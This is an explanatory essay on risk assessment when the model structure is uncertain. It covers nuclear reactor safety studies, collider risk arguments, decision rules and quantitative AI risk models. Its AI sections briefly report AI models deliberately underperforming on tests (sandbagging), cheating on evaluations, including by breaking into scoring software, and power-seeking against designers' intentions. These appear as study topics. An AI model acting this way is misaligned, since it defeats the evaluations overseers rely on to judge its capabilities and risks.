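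Lewis and colleagues approved of event trees and fault trees but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. One of their examples was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disables all the rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. The team had no evidence for preferring one formula to the other.

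The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had missed important accidents. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study appeared. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show core melts to be much rarer than operating experience already implied. The regulator's staff counted 659 reactor-years in the United States and abroad. A record of that length without a melt rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 220 per reactor-year, which is 90 times the study's estimate.

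The Commission then stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to a statement that the anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes. The industry's analysts defended the figure more than the error bounds. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, cites an industry report that said the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

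### What Three Mile Island showed

On 28 March 1979, six months after the review, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor began to lose cooling water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the operators focused on a high water level in one vessel and discounted signs that the cooling circuit was draining. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

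Whether the study had missed this accident depends on how specifically one describes it. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks, interruptions to normal running and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. But a branch labelled "emergency cooling fails" covers the accident only if its probability allows for operators who turn down working pumps because they have misread the plant. The ACRS, which advises the regulator on reactor safety, later had three of its fellows analyse such accidents, and concluded that the way an analyst treats human error can change the result greatly.

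The accident was also weak evidence against the figure of 1 in 20,000. The chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years is 3 per cent at that rate and 15 per cent at 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range.

### Comparing predictions with the record

By the end of 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. Five cores had melted in that time, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, which is about one every 3,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study predicted a far lower rate, but there are several objections to this comparison. The study covered American water-cooled reactors of its time, and Chernobyl had a different design. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima as one event leaves two events, or about 1 in 7,500 reactor-years. With so few events,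 a 90 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 2,400, which includes the study's estimate. The plants also changed over the period, so no single rate describes them all.

Precursors, events in which only part of an accident sequence happens, are more common than accidents. During a test at a German plant, engineers found the emergency shutdown system inoperable. The American regulator's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. They assumed that monthly tests would leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, which gives a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system fails when needed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this is four to five times the study's estimate. But the figure depends on a single event and on the staff's decision to call it a system failure.

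The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses* reanalyzes the 1975 study's two plants about 15 years later. By then engineers had learned that the seals of the pumps that circulate the cooling water can fail, a pathway the 1975 study had not identified. Including it raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at the Surry plant in Virginia tenfold. Yet the estimated frequency of core damage fell, partly because the plant had connected safety systems between its two reactors. The 1975 study had also left out most of the ways operators can rescue a failing plant, so its omissions biased the risk estimate in both directions.

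The reanalysis gave another plant, Grand Gulf, a median core damage frequency of about 1 in a million a year. It also included a warning to treat any figure below 1 in 100,000 with caution, because of events the analysts had not considered.

### Searching for missing pathways

The most direct remedy is to search more thoroughly for missing scenarios. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the seven teams at the ammonia plant combined top-down and bottom-up searches. A top-down search starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. At the three-barrier plant, looking for something that could defeat all the barriers at once would lead to the power supply. A bottom-up search, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), goes through the plant part by part and examines what would follow if a flow or pressure departed from its intended value. Considering flow along an unintended route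 could reveal the stray hose.

Such searches work best where engineers can specify how a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. They describe a procedure by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors that goes through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact in turn, tracing pathways forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms.

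### Adding a leak term

A search does not tell the assessor how much remains unfound. A leak term gives the remainder a probability of its own. If the known pathways cause harm with probabilities pⱼ and all the pathways are independent, an OR gate gives

P = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π (1 − pⱼ)

where Π means the product over all the known pathways. The leak belongs under an OR gate because an unknown pathway can exist alongside the known ones. An assessor with several rival models can put a leak in each and then average as before.

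In structure A of the three-barrier plant, the only known pathway is the failure of all three barriers, which has probability 0.001. The table shows the effect of a leak that bypasses the barriers.

| Leak | Release probability, three barriers | Release probability, four barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.002 | 0.0030 | 0.0021 |

With a leak of 0.002, the fourth barrier cuts the risk by less than a third. Reducing the risk from known pathways cannot bring the total below the leak, so the leak matters most for the plants that look safest. It doesn't show the owner what else to fix. An assessor who has already applied an adjustment factor based on past errors should leave the leak out, to avoid counting unknown pathways twice.

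### Estimating the leak

One way to estimate the probability of a leak is from precursors. Suppose that in 400 demands on the barriers at similar plants, there were two in which a cause missing from the risk model disabled two barriers while the third held. If the third barrier fails one time in ten, the probability of a leak per demand from such causes is 2/400 × 0.1 = 0.0005. But a cause that disables two barriers may well weaken the third. If the third would then fail half the time, the probability is 0.0025.

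Assessors can also estimate the leak by counting past releases that came by pathways missing from the risk models of the time. If 3 of 20 releases at similar plants were of this kind, unknown pathways account for about 15 per cent of the risk. With a known risk of 0.001, the leak is then 0.001 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.0002. This assumes that assessors have become no better at finding pathways, and that unknown pathways are as common among the worst releases as among the small ones that make up most records.

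Where there are no releases to count, an assessor may still be able to bound the total risk without listing pathways. The record of 659 reactor-years without a melt gave a loose bound of this kind. Physicists have a much tighter one for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a form of matter that converts everything it touches. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. This argument can cover mechanisms nobody has thought of, provided that natural collisions would trigger them too.

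### When the safety argument may be wrong

A bound is only as good as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe X at one in a billion has given the probability of X on the condition that its argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

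Suppose that the argument puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10⁻⁴. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ for the risk under a flawed argument, which makes the total a thousand times the stated figure.

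"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into errors of theory, model and calculation. Its example of a model error is a missing pathway. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7 in the fuel.

There is some evidence about the size of P(not A), the probability that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also note that one safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had about 30 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, yet its conclusion was that the risk was below 2 in a billion a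 year.

P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" of its value for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A flaw in a safety argument removes only one reason for thinking the catastrophe unlikely and does not make it likely, so P(X | not A) should be the probability that a well-informed person would give X without the argument. For example, in 2005, after the New York collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because observers can exist only where a planet has survived. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was 10⁻¹² a year, which was lower than the original limit.

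The table shows the total for a stated risk of 10⁻⁹ under different assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 10⁻⁶ | Risk if flawed: 10⁻⁴ | Risk if flawed: 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

The totals vary by a factor of nearly 100,000, so anyone who wants to make a remote risk look serious can do so by choosing the two numbers. Ord and colleagues consider the extreme case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but they argue that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Similarly, in more realistic cases, someone who adds a correction for unknown dangers to one option should also add one to the alternatives and explain why the first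 is larger.

The formula also does not rule out very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues accept that lottery operators correctly calculate chances below one in a million. An undetected flaw in a lottery would give no particular ticket holder a better chance of winning, so P(X | not A) is about as small as the stated figure. Risk estimates for a new experiment or technology usually can't rely on such a symmetry.

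Ord and colleagues reject the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk, on the grounds that almost any value of P(X | not A) will exceed a stated risk of 10⁻⁹. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning, and find that even a 10 per cent chance that it is right would raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

The formula is better at showing that a stated figure is too low to rely on than at supplying a replacement. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses it this way for courts that have to decide whether an experiment may go ahead. The paper cites a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a collider disaster is less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Because that number is so small, a judge would need to consider only the chance that the physics is wrong.

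Calculating a risk to more decimal places does not reduce the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, but adding a second argument can reduce the chance that every argument fails. The 2008 safety analysis of the Geneva collider argues that any black holes would evaporate, that if they were stable they could not shed their electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. If the risk is 10⁻⁴ when every argument fails, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flawed arguments from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰. But if a flaw in the first argument gives the second a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed too, perhaps because both depend on the same theory of gravity, that risk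 falls only to 10⁻⁸.

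## Deciding when the weights cannot be defended

Averaging over rival models and adding a leak term both require probabilities that somebody has to justify. Sometimes nobody can, because the experts disagree or decline to give any. The assessor can still calculate what follows from each model and check whether the decision depends on which one is right.

### Testing a decision against each alternative

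The NRC recommends this approach when a nuclear plant's owner uses probabilistic risk assessment results to support a request, such as one to change how the plant operates. Drouin and colleagues accept that analysts could weight alternative models within a risk assessment, but say that few do so outside earthquake hazard analysis. The NRC's web page for *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, updated in August 2026, still lists their 2017 revision as the latest.

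The plant's owner first lists the assumptions that lack consensus and have an alternative that would change the results. The owner then drops those that do not affect the request. If the request concerns a diesel generator, for example, the relevant accidents are usually those in which the plant loses outside power. The owner can also drop an assumption that belongs to a "consensus model", meaning one that is published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted. This saves work, but the test would miss an error that the whole profession shares.

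The owner then recalculates the risk under alternatives to the remaining assumptions. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the calculated frequency of core damage is 3 in 100,000 a year and the acceptance guideline is 5 in 100,000. The owner can start with an extreme assumption, such as that a doubtful component always fails. If this raises the frequency by a factor of less than about 1.7, the result stays below the guideline, and no other failure probability for that component could change the decision. Otherwise, the owner calculates the failure probability at which the core damage frequency would reach the guideline. If the component's assumed failure probability is 0.01 and the frequency would triple if it always failed, that threshold is about 0.34. The owner then asks whether any credible hypothesis implies a failure probability that high.

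Doubts about structure take more work, because the owner has to redraw fault trees or event trees before recalculating. At the three-barrier plant, structure A has no event for a stray hose, so the owner has no failure probability to raise. The owner can sometimes avoid redrawing if the disputed branch comes late in an accident sequence. If the earlier steps are rare enough, even the worst outcome at that branch leaves the total below the guideline.

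An assumption is "key" if a credible alternative brings the result close to or over the guideline. If the limit for the three-barrier plant is 0.005, the assumptions about the power supply and the hoses are both key, because structures B and C exceed it. If the limit is 0.012, B and C would each pass, but a plant with both weaknesses would fail at 0.0157. Drouin and colleagues therefore want owners to test related assumptions together, such as those about restoring outside power and repairing failed diesel generators.

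A plant owner who finds a key assumption can narrow the request, improve the risk model, or add precautions and monitoring. Drouin and colleagues summarise a hypothetical example from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, which publishes companion guidance. In the example, the owner of a boiling-water reactor wants permission to run the plant for seven days, instead of three, with a cooling system out of service, so that maintenance need not wait for a shutdown. The first results could exceed the guidelines. The analysts bring the results within the guidelines by replacing some pessimistic assumptions about fire with more realistic ones and adding precautions. They then test the key assumptions and identify further precautions wherever an alternative assumption could push the results past the guidelines.

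The NRC's staff examine a request more closely when its mean result leaves less margin below the guideline. If the result is a tenth of the guideline or less, a qualitative argument about uncertainty is generally enough. If it is close to the guideline, the staff expect extra precautions and will probably audit the risk model. If it is clearly above, they usually refuse the request unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk.

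The procedure avoids weights, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are credible. Drouin and colleagues require relevant experts and a sound technical basis. An alternative can delay a request if it barely meets this standard but has no effect if it falls just short. The procedure also gives no rule for choosing between two actions when each is better under a different structure.

### Worst case and regret

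Suppose the owner of the three-barrier plant can afford either a fourth barrier for $1 million or separate power supplies for $4 million. The owner expects one more initiating event before the plant closes, and a release would cost $1,000 million. The loss L(a, k) from action a under structure k is the price of the action plus $1,000 million times the probability of a release. The table lists losses in millions of dollars, and the expected loss uses the earlier weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

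| Action | A: independent barriers | B: shared cause | C: bypass | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth barrier | 1.1 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 4.35 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Separate power supplies | 5.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.68 | 10.0 | 3.9 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from an action and the loss from the best action under the same structure. If B is true, an owner who built the fourth barrier loses 11.1 when separate supplies would have cost 4.7, so the regret is 6.4. Three rules for choosing an action are then

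expected loss: minimise Σ wₖ L(a, k)

worst case: minimise maxₖ L(a, k)

minimax regret: minimise maxₖ [L(a, k) − min_b L(b, k)]

where b ranges over all the available actions. The fourth barrier has the lower expected loss, but separate supplies have the lower maximum regret.

Separate supplies also have the better worst case, but that result depends on how often crews leave hoses connected. If they did so twice as often, the losses under C would rise to 11.1 with the fourth barrier and 15.0 with separate supplies. The worst-case rule would then favour the fourth barrier, even though neither action addresses the hoses. Minimax regret would still favour separate supplies, because the difference between the two actions under C would still be 3.9.

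Neither the worst case nor the largest regret depends on how likely a structure is. If old drawings made a shared supply very improbable, minimax regret would still favour separate supplies until somebody removed structure B from the list. The fourth barrier would then be better under every remaining structure. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an action if another is at least as good in every case and better in some, so the owner would no longer need a rule to choose between the two options.

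Manski points out that a planner who can divide a population between two actions can reduce the maximum regret further. Suppose a company has 100 such plants, all with the same unknown structure. Separating the supplies at 62 of them and adding a barrier at the other 38 limits the average regret to about $2.4 million per plant, whichever structure is right. The company will make the wrong choice at some plants, but it avoids the risk of making it at all 100.

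### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-term plans whose consequences are hard to predict. The analyst starts with a proposed action, calculates its results under many models and looks for the conditions in which it performs badly. The planners then change the action or look for another that performs acceptably in more cases.

For the owner, the fourth barrier performs badly only under B. It is better than separate supplies by 3.9 under A and C and worse by 6.4 under B, so it has the lower expected loss as long as B's weight is below

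3.9 / (3.9 + 6.4) = 0.38

The owner only needs to judge whether B's weight is above or below 0.38. How the remaining weight is split between A and C doesn't matter.

Knowing why the fourth barrier fails also suggests a better design. Giving the new barrier its own battery would cost another $1 million and stop the shared cause from disabling it. The losses under A, B and C would be $2.1 million, $3.1 million and $7.1 million, each within $1 million of the loss from the best available action. The expected loss, about $3.1 million, is also lower than for either original action. But the owner has checked this option only against A, B and C, and it could still fail in a way that none of them includes.

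### Climate models as a partly identified set

Some disagreements between models would remain even with unlimited data of the kind scientists can collect. Manski compares them to missing records. Suppose a plant has had 100 incidents, but records survive for only 80, of which 4 ended in a release. The lost records could include anywhere from 0 to 20 releases, so between 4 and 24 per cent of the incidents ended in one. A longer history with the same share of lost records would not remove this uncertainty. Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified, because data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value. An analyst who assumes that the lost records resemble the surviving ones gets exactly 5 per cent, but has to defend that assumption. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

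In his view, climate models are also only partially identified. Nobody can observe how the climate would have changed over the past century with different emissions, and measurements from before modern instruments are incomplete. Several dozen research groups have built climate models, and historical data have not established which is best.

Manski therefore objects to combining the models into one projection. For squared errors, algebra guarantees that the average of differing predictions is more accurate than the models are on average. This is a common defence of averaging, but the average can still be less accurate than one of the models. Suppose two models predict 2°C and 4°C of warming and the true figure is 5°C. Their average prediction, 3°C, has a squared error of 4. That is less than 5, the average of the two models' squared errors, but more than the second model's squared error of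 1.

In 2021, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed treating each credible model as possibly correct and choosing a climate policy by minimax regret. A moderate policy risks greater damage from warming, while an aggressive one risks spending more on cutting emissions than the avoided damage is worth. Manski and his colleagues compared these costs using an integrated assessment model, which links emissions, climate and the economy. Manski accepts that a policy chosen this way can be called only "reasonable", not optimal. Someone who relied on one theory alone could claim to have found the optimal policy, but Manski considers that claim fragile.

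The comparison with lost records is imperfect because a set of climate models may not contain the truth, especially if the models share an error, whereas the range of 4 to 24 per cent must contain the true share for those 100 incidents. Manski acknowledges that decision theory deals only with possibilities on the decision-maker's list. The most extreme models can also determine the maximum regret, so someone still has to decide whether the hottest models are credible enough to include.

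### Paying to find out which structure is right

Climate scientists cannot inspect the future, but the plant's owner can send someone to trace the power cables. The most that perfect information about the structure can be worth, in expected loss, is

minₐ Σ wₖ L(a, k) − Σ wₖ minₐ L(a, k)

The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen now, and the second is the expected loss if the owner learns the structure before choosing. With the original two actions and weights, the difference is 4.35 − 2.75 = 1.60, or $1.6 million.

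All of this value comes from learning whether B is true. Distinguishing A from C is worth nothing here, because the fourth barrier is the better action under both. That would change if the owner could also pay for regular hose checks.

The decision to inspect hardly depends on the weights, even though the calculation uses them. If tracing the cables costs $0.1 million and gives a certain answer, it is worth doing for any weight on B between about 2 and 97 per cent. Inspecting also reduces the maximum regret from $3.9 million to $0.1 million, the price of the inspection, and the worst-case loss from $10.0 million to $6.2 million.

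An imperfect inspection can still be worthwhile. Manski notes that the regret from a decision based on data is the probability of choosing wrongly times the resulting loss. If the inspector misses a shared supply one time in ten and never reports one that is not there, the regret under B is 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.64 plus the price of the inspection, which is still far below 3.9.

### Whether refusing weights only hides them

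A Bayesian can object that an owner who refuses to state weights uses them anyway. Separate supplies have the lower expected loss only if B's weight is above 0.38, so an owner who chooses them to minimise expected loss acts as if B were at least that likely. Leaving a structure off the list has the same effect as giving it zero weight. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

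Under minimax regret, adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two, which violates a basic requirement of consistent choice. Suppose the owner could also pay $0.5 million for hose checks that eliminate the bypass, with losses of 1.5, 11.2 and 1.5. The maximum regret would then be 6.4 for the fourth barrier, 8.5 for separate supplies and 6.5 for hose checks. Adding hose checks would make the owner switch from separate supplies to the fourth barrier, even though the rule does not select hose checks.

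One reply is that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are, as Manski points out, mathematical constructs inferred from a pattern of choices, so they need not describe what anyone believes. An owner may separate the supplies to limit the loss from a mistake, without having a definite view about how likely a shared supply is.

Another reply is that a table of losses opens the choice to inspection by showing the result under each structure, though an assessor who uses weights can show those results too. A critic can add or remove a structure, or apply a different rule, and see what changes. A single average can hide that one expert gave B a weight of 0.05 and another gave it 0.45, but analysts can also publish the individual weights. A list of structures can be just as arbitrary as a set of weights.

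An owner who is averse to structural uncertainty can also keep the weights and use a criterion that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005 and Borgonovo and colleagues describe. Before averaging the expected losses under the different structures, the analyst applies a function that gives large losses extra importance. If the function squares the losses, the fourth barrier scores 37.1 and separate supplies score 35.5, so separate supplies are slightly better even though B's weight is only 0.25. The function makes the owner's caution explicit, and the weights can still represent what the experts believe.

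People who disagree about the weights can often use the break-even value of 0.38 to check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If they all want the lowest expected loss, experts who give B weights of 0.05 and 0.25, both below 0.38, can agree to build the fourth barrier. If one gives B a weight of 0.25 and another gives it 0.5, they would choose differently, so they have a reason to pay for the inspection before building anything.

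## What current AI risk models hold fixed

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced AI models to model systemic risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on which ones qualify. A developer could therefore claim to comply by using a single risk model whose structure nobody has compared with an alternative. The best-documented AI risk models each use a single structure of this kind and represent uncertainty only in the numbers.

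### Carlsmith's six premises

An early example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He divided the claim into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

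| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced capabilities, at an affordable cost | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 0.80 |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 0.40 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
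| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is about 5 per cent. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

In the same year, Froolow's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* replaced the single probabilities with distributions and propagated them through the same six premises. As a simplified example of the effect, suppose that the third and fifth premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 0.05 or 0.75, which still averages 0.40. If they vary independently, the product is 0.08 per cent in a quarter of cases, 1.2 per cent in half and 18 per cent in the other quarter. The mean is still 5 per cent, but the median is only 1.2 per cent. Froolow's results were skewed in the same way.

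In every run, however, a catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. A developer might cause a catastrophe by carelessly deploying a dangerous system, even though a safe system would have been easy to build. The third premise would then be false, so no choice of distributions would include this case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a common misuse of long chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six obstacles to Donald Trump's winning the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance of passing each gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won, and although one outcome cannot prove a probability wrong, Yudkowsky's objection is to the reasoning. People may forget that a candidate who has passed five obstacles is probably strong enough to pass the sixth. They may also hesitate to give any step a probability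 near 1, and overlook other routes to the same result. Changing the probabilities can correct the first two mistakes, but including other routes requires changing the model's structure.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier premises, which answers part of the objection. He also acknowledged that a long list of premises can bias an estimate downwards. He defended explicit numbers as clearer than vague words and easier for readers to dispute. His 5 per cent covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises.

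### From attackers to yearly losses

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a more detailed method for harms that unfold in identifiable steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six stages. The assessor chooses scenarios, breaks each into parameters and estimates the risk without AI. The assessor then selects tests of AI capability, asks experts how the parameters would change with the test results, and combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The basic formula is

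yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminals break into a small or medium-sized company, steal its data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled teams of around ten people, and that 40 per cent of the teams attacked companies of that size. They also assumed that 40 per cent of those teams both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of the teams that did both broke in through flaws in public-facing software. This left about 10 teams, with a 90 per cent range from 1 to 40.

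The estimate for attempts per attacker has a most likely value of 200 a year and a range from 75 to 500. The most likely value falls between an estimate of 150, based on the work each attack requires, and one of 350, based on past attacks.

The researchers calculated the probability of success from a chain of steps chosen from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds. Where a tactic has several techniques, an OR gate joins those that attackers can all try, and a "choice" gate joins those from which they can pick only one.

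With invented figures for the rest of the formula, 10 attackers making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year. If an attack had four steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success, 125 attempts would succeed. If each successful attack caused a loss of $400,000, the yearly loss would be $50 million.

To add AI to the model, the researchers used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts what each parameter would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. If AI raised the attempts in the invented example from 200 to 300 and the probability of one step from 0.5 to 0.75, the yearly loss would rise by a factor of 2.25, to about $112 million. The researchers call such an increase "uplift".

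In each Monte Carlo run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. One run may have 3 attackers and another 30, but every run has the same steps, connections and gates. As Murray and colleagues put it, all the randomness reflects uncertainty about parameters.

The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice errors. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers can catch bad probabilities. The test included no structural errors, such as a missing step or a wrong gate, so it does not show whether reviewers would notice those.

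### Choices that stay the same in every run

The SaferAI researchers openly list many of their simplifications. The last column below gives the direction in which each probably moves the estimate.

| Choice | What it leaves out | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak terms are zero | Routes to success that the network does not contain | Too low |
| The number of attackers does not vary with their chance of success | People who join in because attacks have become easier | Too low |
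| Scenarios are mostly of historically common kinds | New combinations of attacker, target and method | Total too low |
| Experts' ranges concern average values | Rare, extremely large losses | Too low |
| Test results are accurate | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal | Too low |
| Defences do not change in response to AI | New or improved protection | Too high |
| Attackers have full access to AI's dangerous capabilities | Safeguards that work | Too high |
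| Each step either succeeds or fails | Partial success that affects later steps | Either way |

The researchers give reasons for several of these choices. Their categories of attacker, target and method produce 560 combinations, too many to examine in detail, so they study only a selection. They accept that this may miss something like an AI agent using a self-spreading AI program against driverless cars, but they expect such novel scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period they consider. They leave out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They leave out safeguards because determined attackers can still get round most of them.

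The assumption that test results show what an AI model can do may matter most. Evaluators may not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that adding a node for this possibility to the network would introduce a common cause of underestimation across all the risk models, and that it would have more influence than any other parameter, including those they elicited.

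The boundary of a scenario is also a structural choice. In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal steals passwords and sells them, so much of the harm depends on what the buyers do. The risk model includes only buyers who use the passwords for ransomware, and it covers that last stage in less detail than the theft. The researchers suggest that later work could link the separate risk models.

### Results and their use

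In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task in both tests.

The estimated loss fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Human experts had estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five security specialists. In its written reasons, it suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the means. At least part of the fall may therefore be an artefact of how the model expressed uncertainty.

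The researchers could compare the two kinds of estimate in the scenario that the human experts had also assessed. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as attackers and damage were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so halving the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage reduces the loss to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the total increase were much higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

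Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Comparisons remove some errors. If 80 per cent of the ransomware groups both stole and encrypted data, instead of 40 per cent, the losses with and without AI would both double and the uplift would stay the same. But setting leak terms to zero can distort comparisons too, because an omitted route that only AI makes possible would add only to the losses with AI. If such a route added $50 million a year to the invented example, the uplift would rise from 2.25 to 3.25.

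### When the scoring rule matters more than the interval

Even a single test result depends on a decision about what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In an invented example, a model that cheats in some of its attempts has a time horizon of 10 hours, with an interval from 5 to 30 hours, if those attempts count as failures, and 80 hours if they count as successes.

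The upper end of the interval is 3 times the 10-hour estimate, while changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by 8, to 80 hours. An analyst who propagated the interval would rarely draw a value that high.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends partly on what the risk model is for. An attacker gains little from an AI model that fakes a result. But if the AI model cheats by breaking into the software that scores it, the cheating may be evidence of hacking ability. An assessor who cannot decide which rule is right can calculate the risk under each.

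### Two other methods

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and four co-authors, proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that could trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The threshold proposal puts more emphasis on how causes interact. It also includes defences as nodes, so an assessor could represent better protection, which SaferAI's nine risk models leave out.

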